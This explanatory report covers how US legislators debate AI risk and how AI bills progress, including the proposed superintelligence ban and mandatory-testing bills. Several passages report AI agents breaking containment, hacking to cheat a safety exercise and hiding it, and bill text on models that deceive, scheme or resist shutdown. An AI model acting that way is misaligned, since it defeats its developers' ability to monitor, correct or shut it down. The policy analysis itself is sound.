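# How legislators publicly debate AI risk, and what that debate does to AI law

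## Where legislators talk about AI and how a law is made

Members of national legislatures have argued in earnest about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, but much of that argument takes place outside the procedures that produce law. In the United States in September 2026, for example, members of Congress responded quickly and publicly after AI companies warned that their newest systems were becoming dangerous. On September 15, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson told a press conference that the companies could police themselves, and Representative Lori Trahan promoted her AI bill at an event that also featured Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Two days later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had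 cleared committee, none of which had reached the House floor, although the House passed a bill that week on data centers' energy costs. By September 18, according to McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026), the House had gone home until after the November election.

Informal debate means what legislators say outside legislative procedure, in posts, interviews, op-eds, podcasts, press conferences and public events. Formal policy means bills, committee hearings and markups, amendments, votes and the laws that result. Trahan did both in 2026, speaking on stage and working on a bill, but only the bill could create legal obligations for companies.

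### What legislators mean by AI risk

Most of the debate concerns large AI models, programs that companies train on enormous quantities of text, code and images. These models can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators who speak of "AI risk" may mean quite different dangers, and a letter of November 19, 2026 from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) covers most of them. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, writes about young people who cannot find a first job, families with rising energy bills and farmers who may lose water to data centers. These everyday harms require no further advance in the technology. He also asks for action on "cyber and biorisk", where the danger is that someone misuses a model to do harm he would otherwise lack the skill to do, such as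 breaking into a power company's network or making a pathogen.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, perhaps because it has copied itself onto computers its makers do not run. It can happen without an ill-meaning user. Fearing this outcome, Hickenlooper suggests that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves. The idea gained ground in September 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A break-in is not yet loss of control if the developer can still shut the model down, and legislators disagree about how strongly such incidents suggest that loss of control will follow. Legislators also need different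 bills for different dangers, since an off switch for frontier models would not lower a family's electricity bill.

### Between a post and a vote

A post on X reaches voters, donors and reporters but has no legal effect. On election night in November 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told a user who wanted "televised trials" of technology executives that someone would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Markey's post only promised subpoenas, and his party would not control any committee until January.

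At a hearing, committee members question witnesses, usually in public and with the cameras in mind. A hearing cannot change the law, but a witness who knowingly lies to Congress commits a crime, and one who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt. Committees differ in who can issue a subpoena. The campaign group Future of Life Institute noted in a May 2026 guide for congressional staff that the chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee can subpoena witnesses without the senior minority member's consent, and that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted the same power.

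A floor speech goes into the official record but has no legal effect. The chamber is often nearly empty, and the main audience is people who later read the record or watch the clip. When Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave a floor speech on September 15 calling for independent testing of AI, it didn't require anyone to do anything. But senators can also make motions and formal requests on the floor, and those do have legal effect.

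Legislators send letters to companies and government departments, and very often to the press as well. The recipient can generally ignore a letter unless the legislator can back it up with a subpoena. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a letter that Senator Jim Banks sent to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026, asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on a new Pentagon committee on advanced AI. Banks had to ask because the law that created the committee didn't require such a briefing. The same law does require briefings on a separate Pentagon team for testing AI models, within 30 days of each major milestone.

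In private briefings and interviews, the only audience is members and their staff, who can ask questions they would rather not ask on camera. These meetings affect the law only if someone later uses what they learned in a bill or an investigation. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went to the Capitol on December 1, 2026 for a closed-door interview with members of two House committees, while Congress was arguing over chip sales to China.

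The word "caucus" has two uses in Congress. An issue caucus is a voluntary club that can host speakers and circulate ideas but cannot subpoena a witness or amend a bill. Both chambers have one for AI. A party caucus is all the members of one party in a chamber, and it chooses the leaders who decide what reaches the floor. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland published an AI plan while challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He lost on December 1, 2026. Closed party meetings can also show priorities better than press conferences do. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch on September 15, at the height of the public alarm, did not discuss AI regulation in depth.

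### How a bill becomes law in the United States

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a bill's route as "rarely predictable", but the process has standard stages. Any member can easily introduce a bill, which is one reason there were dozens of AI bills by mid-September, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The chamber then refers each bill to a committee that covers its subject, and most go no further.

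Some bills get a hearing and then a markup, the committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Markups are slow and undramatic, but they settle much of a law's content. On June 25, 2026 the House Science Committee marked up ten AI bills, in a session described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). One of them, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that grew out of the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. The bill authorized $20 million a year for the office. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. The committee approved the bill unanimously. House Science Committee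 Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that members adopted other amendments by voice vote, without a count.

Next the bill needs floor time. In the House, the majority's leaders decide which bills come up, and a simple majority can pass them. In the Senate, any member can prolong debate, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes, so in practice most contested bills need 60. The November 2026 election raised the Democrats' total to 56 Senate seats, so from January such a bill will need four Republican votes if every Democrat supports it, and more if any don't. The two chambers must then pass identical text, and the president signs or vetoes it. President Trump might veto a bill regulating AI, since he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House,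 and Democrats won about 259 seats.

Unfinished bills die when a two-year Congress ends. Axios (2024) reported that the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024, including the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers a permanent shared computing resource. The act did not become law before that Congress ended, so its sponsors had to start again. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) includes the act in a list of ten bills, and the committee approved it a second time, 29–0. It will die again unless it becomes law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

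### Committee chairs and their territory

A committee chair can stop a bill by not scheduling it for a hearing or markup, and committees receive far more bills than they can consider. A chair's party can also threaten to withdraw a bill already on the agenda. At the June markup, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a data-center bill if she even offered an amendment about effects on nearby communities, and she did not offer it.

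Bypassing a committee chair is possible but difficult. In the House, 218 signatures on a discharge petition force a bill out of committee, though some signers must usually defy their own party's leaders. The Senate can put a bill directly on its calendar, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* explains, but the bill may then stay there until the majority leader calls it up.

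No single committee owns AI. The main claims, following the Future of Life Institute guide, are these:

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Research and technical standards | Commerce | Science |
| Consumer protection | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| Courts and law enforcement | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Cybersecurity and domestic security | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
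| Export controls on chips | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |

The overlap between committees affects how members write bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI, Trahan wants safety work in the Commerce Department, and Lieu's bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Each choice strengthens a different committee's claim to oversee the result.

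A new committee might resolve this. In his letter, Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee on AI, a special panel for that one subject, while Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how best to move quickly. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions.

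### Three ways around the usual route

Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Party leaders normally check for objections beforehand. An older Congressional Research Service memo describes the "hotline", a recorded message to every Senate office asking whether anyone opposes a bill. AI safety bills still draw objections, and in September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of them. The same month, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek consent for his bill requiring a company-controlled AI "kill switch". He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he was unsure whether anyone would object.

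Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill on spending, taxes or the debt limit by simple majority, because the rules cap the time for debate. A senator can challenge any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and keeping such a provision takes 60 votes. A rule requiring companies to test frontier models would probably not survive such a challenge.

The annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, has produced much more AI law. Congress treats it as a bill that must pass every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through this bill. The version that became law in December 2025 required the Pentagon to plan for AI that might match human intelligence and to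 notify Congress when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. It also restricted the use of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in defense and intelligence systems. Few of these provisions made news. Most apply to what the government buys and uses, and largely don't affect companies that sell chatbots to the public.

### Preemption

Supporters of lighter AI regulation have tried to use both the budget and defense bills to pass preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, Congress can replace state rules with a national standard, set a minimum and let states go further, or remove state rules and put little in their place. A moratorium, which is a temporary federal ban on state AI laws, comes close to the last option. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one from the 2025 budget bill. According to the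 law firm Fisher Phillips, negotiators kept a similar measure out of the defense bill that December.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft bill, would require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and would override state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Whether that is a fair exchange for the states depends on how strong the federal rules are and how much the states would lose. They could lose a good deal, since in September 2026 alone California's governor signed laws on certifying AI evaluators, on companion chatbots and on employers who leave firing decisions to AI.

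### Parliamentary systems

In Britain and most other parliamentary systems, the government comes from the legislature's majority and controls most of its timetable. Ministers introduce nearly all the bills that become law, and party discipline usually gets them passed. A British committee can amend a government bill, but its chair cannot block it. An ordinary member's AI bill has little chance of passing unless ministers give it time, so public campaigning there mostly aims to change ministers' minds. In the European Union, the European Commission proposes most laws, and the elected Parliament and the national governments negotiate the text.

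### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **September 2023:** Schumer opens a series of closed-door Senate forums on AI.
- **September 11, 2024:** The House Science Committee approves nine AI bills.
- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strip the state-law moratorium from the budget bill.
- **December 17, 2025:** The Senate passes the defense bill with its AI provisions, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) records.
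- **Early June 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan release their draft.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **June 25, 2026:** The House Science Committee approves ten AI bills.
- **September 2026:** Warnings about frontier models multiply, the House leaves early, and Trump and AI executives sign a voluntary safety accord.
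- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both chambers.
- **December 1, 2026:** Senate Democrats re-elect Schumer as leader.

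## The case for banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would restrict AI companies more than almost any other proposal in Congress. Sanders is a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most mental work. It would also impose a development pause, a legally required halt to building more capable AI, until a new federal department has written safety rules. They announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and released its text on September 23.

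### The argument

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies that build frontier models admit that they may lose control of them.
2. The harm from losing control could be irreversible.
3. The companies will not stop on their own.
4. So the law has to stop them, and agreements with other countries have to stop everyone else.

The sponsors cite the AI industry's own statements and accidents. Company leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology", Sen. Bernie Sanders said in his office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The release's main example is from July 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. One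 message read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the agents' activity.

The release does not mention that the agents were taking part in a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment and tried to hide the cheating. This was a failure to contain and monitor the agents, not a full loss of control. Still, nobody could correct the agents during the two weeks when nobody knew what they were doing, so the incident supports much of the sponsors' case.

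Some people inside the AI industry also support a ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two employees who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. These are personal judgments that nobody can check as they would an accident rate, but the people making them have a financial interest in the technology going ahead.

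Sanders has described the possible harm on several scales. At the bill's unveiling, he spoke of an event like the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He went further in an earlier Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, writing of a fear that "a super-intelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet". In a December speech to the Senate, he allowed that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" but said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This reasoning works even if catastrophe is fairly unlikely, because an unnecessary pause would delay progress by some years, while a catastrophe might leave no survivors.

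But that reasoning supports a pause better than a permanent ban. Someone who would rather be safe than sorry can wait until the technology is safe and then go ahead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, takes roughly this position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. He opposes the bill, however, because its ban is permanent and applies to only one country.

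The sponsors doubt that companies will stop by themselves, and they point to promises the companies have already made. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders reminded the three chief executives of these promises in an August letter, published in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). According to the press release, none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model the week before the letter, but a company that delays a release can still build the next model. Each promise is also conditional, and although Sanders thinks the summer's incidents met the condition, each company decides that for itself.

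Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, said his colleagues carry on despite their fears because there is money in it and because they believe they are racing developers who would be less careful. If he is right, a company that stops alone loses business and may not make the world any safer. Casar says cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". If a law bound every American company, none could use its American competitors as an excuse to continue.

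The law would not bind anyone in China, so the sponsors want agreements with other countries. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In an interview transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar asks for "nonproliferation of artificial superintelligence". The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on a ban and would support the ban with export controls. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked that week for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The American pause would begin without waiting for China to agree, and Casar acknowledges that people in the tech industry object to this. There is a separate dispute over whether the pause would give China the lead.

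### What the bill says

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as either AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or AI that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A system can therefore be illegal under the second definition even if it doesn't outperform people at most tasks.

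The first definition changed during September. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar released at the start of the month covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have banned systems that were only as good as a person. The later text requires better than human performance, but doesn't specify which people to measure against or how many tasks make up "most". The meaning of "superintelligence" has also become less clear. The day before the sponsors released their text, President Trump told the United Nations that he would now call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

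The pause covers a different and much larger group of systems than the ban. It applies to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as any system whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would start at once and end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It would have no fixed end date, so a president who disliked the law could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty. The companies would have a strong reason to want the department up and running, though.

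After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage, with help from an expert advisory board. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

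People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the press release calls "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

The provision with the widest reach may be the one on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to:

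- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- give "uplift" to someone designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The September 3 press release also lists subverting shutdown commands among the abilities the sponsors want to ban. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of the listed abilities, and deployment inside a company would count.

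### Would a model on sale today be illegal?

Suppose a company sells programmers a frontier model that can write software, run experiments and search for security flaws. The model's size matters for the pause, while the precursor rule depends on what the model can do.

The research trait is the easiest to apply. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A lawyer could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill says "automate or greatly accelerate", and Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

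When the sponsors introduced the bill, they made the argument harder for themselves by saying that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Those are two of the six traits. A prosecutor who wanted a third could point to the OpenAI agents that tried to conceal their cheating in July. On the sponsors' own account of what current models can do, the bill would very probably ban the programmers' model.

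The consequences would reach beyond the developer, because investors fund the model and a business that keeps a downloaded copy possesses it. Reason also notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. AI companies would struggle to say they hadn't known about the risk, since they publish reports describing their own models' hacking skills.

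Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, whether or not it has caused harm. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons suggests an answer, since building a bomb at home is illegal even if it never goes off. But the comparison is weaker for the traits on the list, because a bomb has little use except to destroy things, while a model that can find a way into a hospital's network can also help the hospital fix the weakness.

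Casar came closest to answering Reason's criticism two months before it was published, when he told reporters on September 23 that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". He was right about the pause, which does not cover smaller models, but he did not address the precursor rule. The sponsors' better defense is probably that the department can supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a model could stay on the market once its developer had removed the listed ones. That defense depends largely on whether a developer can remove a capability such as hacking and still have a model that programmers want to buy.

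The sponsors may instead mean exactly what the text says. They cite the abilities of current models as the reason for acting now, so a bill that left those models untouched would make little sense. In that case, Reason has described the bill correctly and the sponsors would not call it a mistake. But taking some products off the market is harder to explain to voters than banning superintelligence, and it was not what Casar emphasized in his September remarks.

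### Sanders's public campaign

Sanders was speaking about AI well before this bill. His Guardian op-ed describes a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, who told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. The op-ed mentions human control of the planet in its opening paragraph and at the very end, but spends much more space on jobs, surveillance, lonely teenagers and the electricity that data centers use. Sanders later introduced bills on these more immediate subjects, including the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt new data centers, and one that would create a public wealth fund through a one-time tax on AI companies' stock. He has also held an event with American and Chinese scientists, which fits his argument that the two countries need to cooperate.

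On September 3, Sanders wrote on X that the world needed "an immediate global PAUSE on advanced AI development". Marcus said he had no objection to the post, which left out the bill's permanent ban and prison terms. Another user, Andrew Curran, wrongly told his followers that the bill would pause *all* AI development in the United States. When Marcus copied the two posts into his article, Curran's had 309,000 views and Sanders's had 111,000.

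On September 15 Sanders appeared alongside Steve Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Both men think unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly, though they agree on little else (Barrett, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*). They had already both opposed data centers. Bannon can reach Republican voters whom Sanders can't, but he has no vote in Congress, and his appearance did not bring the bill a Republican sponsor. The same week, Sanders hosted a private briefing with experts for his colleagues.

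Then, on December 2, Sanders declared on the Senate floor that AI was a "national emergency". Such a declaration gives a president special powers under existing laws, but Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that it gives a senator none. The speech was position-taking, a public statement of a view for an audience. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, described it as part of a political strategy built around human survival and a superintelligence ban.

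Sanders told the Senate that voters had sent an "unmistakable message" in November, when they passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. Those votes show opposition to data centers, but a person can vote against one because of the noise or the electric bill and have no opinion on superintelligence. A Politico poll that Giella cites is better evidence for Sanders's case. It found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though people who see that risk may not support this particular ban.

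### Casar's narrower ban

Casar has begun looking for a narrower measure that might pass. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, meaning recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" to do this would be "a really important priority" in the next Congress and might even attract Republicans. The ban would last only until people had better control of the situation, so Marcus's objection to a permanent ban would not apply. Hickenlooper has also suggested that Congress consider such a ban.

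A skinny bill would still have to define what it bans. When the podcast asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The closest provision is the trait about automating or greatly accelerating AI research, but using that as the definition would again raise the problem of models already on sale. Casar would have to distinguish an engineer who asks a model to write training code from a system that designs its own successor without any human decisions. Most work at an AI company probably falls between these cases, and the share done by people keeps changing.

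### Sponsors and status

News reports on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act name only Sanders in the Senate and Casar in the House as sponsors. Even sympathetic groups have expressed reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the two "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but asked for a more measured approach.

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, in September, and neither chamber has passed it. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and Gioino expects Sanders to reintroduce it that month with a Democratic majority. Democratic chairs could then give the bill the hearing and markup that Republican chairs had little reason to schedule. It would still need Republican votes to pass the Senate and the signature of the president, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to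 control" AI.

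## The case for mandatory testing and federal oversight

Many members of Congress who worry about frontier models would let companies keep building them, subject to mandatory federal checks. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican whose bill would let the government order a model shut down, said that "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The members who take this view come from both parties, and they disagree about who should run the checks and what should happen when a model fails.

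### The shared argument

Supporters of mandatory testing point first to what models can already do. In September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their testing bill. They wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt that agents could seriously damage computer networks (quoted in Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

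Someone then has to judge whether a model is safe. The developer knows its model best but is under commercial pressure to release it. Hawley and Blumenthal concluded that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The government already does some testing informally, but a voluntary program lasts only as long as the companies and the administration both want it. Hawley told Roll Call he was glad of the testing but wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

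Sanders and Casar could accept all of that. They disagree with this group about whether outsiders can check a model well enough for development to continue in the meantime. If outsiders can, a permanent ban gives up the benefits of better AI for little extra safety; otherwise, testing may mostly make people feel safer. A tester can show that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists "scheming behavior", such as a system hiding its true capabilities, among the risks to test for. These limits are a good reason to want more than tests, and most of the proposals add some power to restrict a model.

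Members of Congress have also asked the executive branch to act without waiting for a law. In May 2026, 35 of them wrote to the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

### What each proposal would require

| Proposal | Who must comply | What they must do | Who enforces | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Developers of systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations | Join a federal testing program and hand over code, data and the model itself on request | Energy Department | Not mentioned |
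| Lieu–Moran bill (July 2026) | Companies that sell access to a model built with over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Keep a working off switch, report incidents within 15 days and obey shutdown orders | Department of Homeland Security | No override of state AI rules |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill (July 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Publish risk reports and report incidents within 72 hours; bigger companies also publish safety frameworks and undergo audits | Commerce Department, the attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
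| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft (as reported in September 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm | Commerce secretary, with details unsettled | Overrides state AI laws |
| Cantwell framework (October 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Meet federal standards, pass an independent audit before release and report incidents | Undecided | Cantwell opposes an override if the federal standard is weak |

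Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate almost a year before the warnings of September 2026. It would give the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to hand over their model weights on request. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Testers would attack the model as a skilled criminal might and give the developer a report on the dangers they found. A company that refused to take part could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that took part could still release its model after a report of serious dangers.

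The sponsors mainly want the results to help Congress write a fuller law. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for use if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to cut off users or shut a model down after a serious incident. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk fines of up to $20 million a day. A model that resists shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its makers did not intend could trigger an order even if it has hurt nobody. The bill applies to companies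 that offer a model through a hosted service, so it does not cover a developer that keeps its models entirely for its own use, and it may not cover one that only publishes weights for others to download.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the most detailed of these proposals, and its requirements grow with the size of the company. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on a new model's risks by the time it releases the model. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An outside auditor checks each year whether the company follows the framework. For companies that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, a federally licensed organization must also judge, at least every six months, whether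 the framework is adequate, which the annual audit does not assess.

The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If such a risk is imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

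The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would override state laws with no time limit, but on fewer subjects than its sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act. Reports often give the FRONTIER Act's override a three-year limit, as Roll Call did in September, but that limit comes from the June draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. Two of the draft's main sections on developers' safety duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the July bill, states could still protect children, apply their general laws to AI companies and regulate how businesses use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws the sponsors want to override, including California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. However, the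 bill only bars "new substantive obligations", so a state might argue in court that its existing law survives.

Lieu praised Obernolte and Trahan for their June draft but thought it was "a little dangerous to have a ceiling rather than a floor", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). House plans from November 2026 would set only a floor and keep stronger state laws.

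In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has been drafting a separate bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published any text when Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described the bill, based on conversations with a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The bill would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could ask them to prove they were meeting it. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

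Cantwell, who was not in those talks, released six principles in October but no bill text. The strictest, from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), is that a company should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that the model meets federal standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would write the standards. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that national security experts might test whether a model can design a nuclear weapon, while private testers might check whether agents can deceive their operators and escape.

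### A worked example

Suppose a very large developer is about to release a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The company's own tests show that the model can break into other companies' computer systems, though it has not attacked anyone yet.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the developer would already be in the testing program, because its duties begin when it takes steps to start training. The Energy Department could demand the weights and try the hacking itself. The bill doesn't explicitly require the developer to report its own finding unprompted, though the department could ask for it. The developer could then release the model, whatever the department found.

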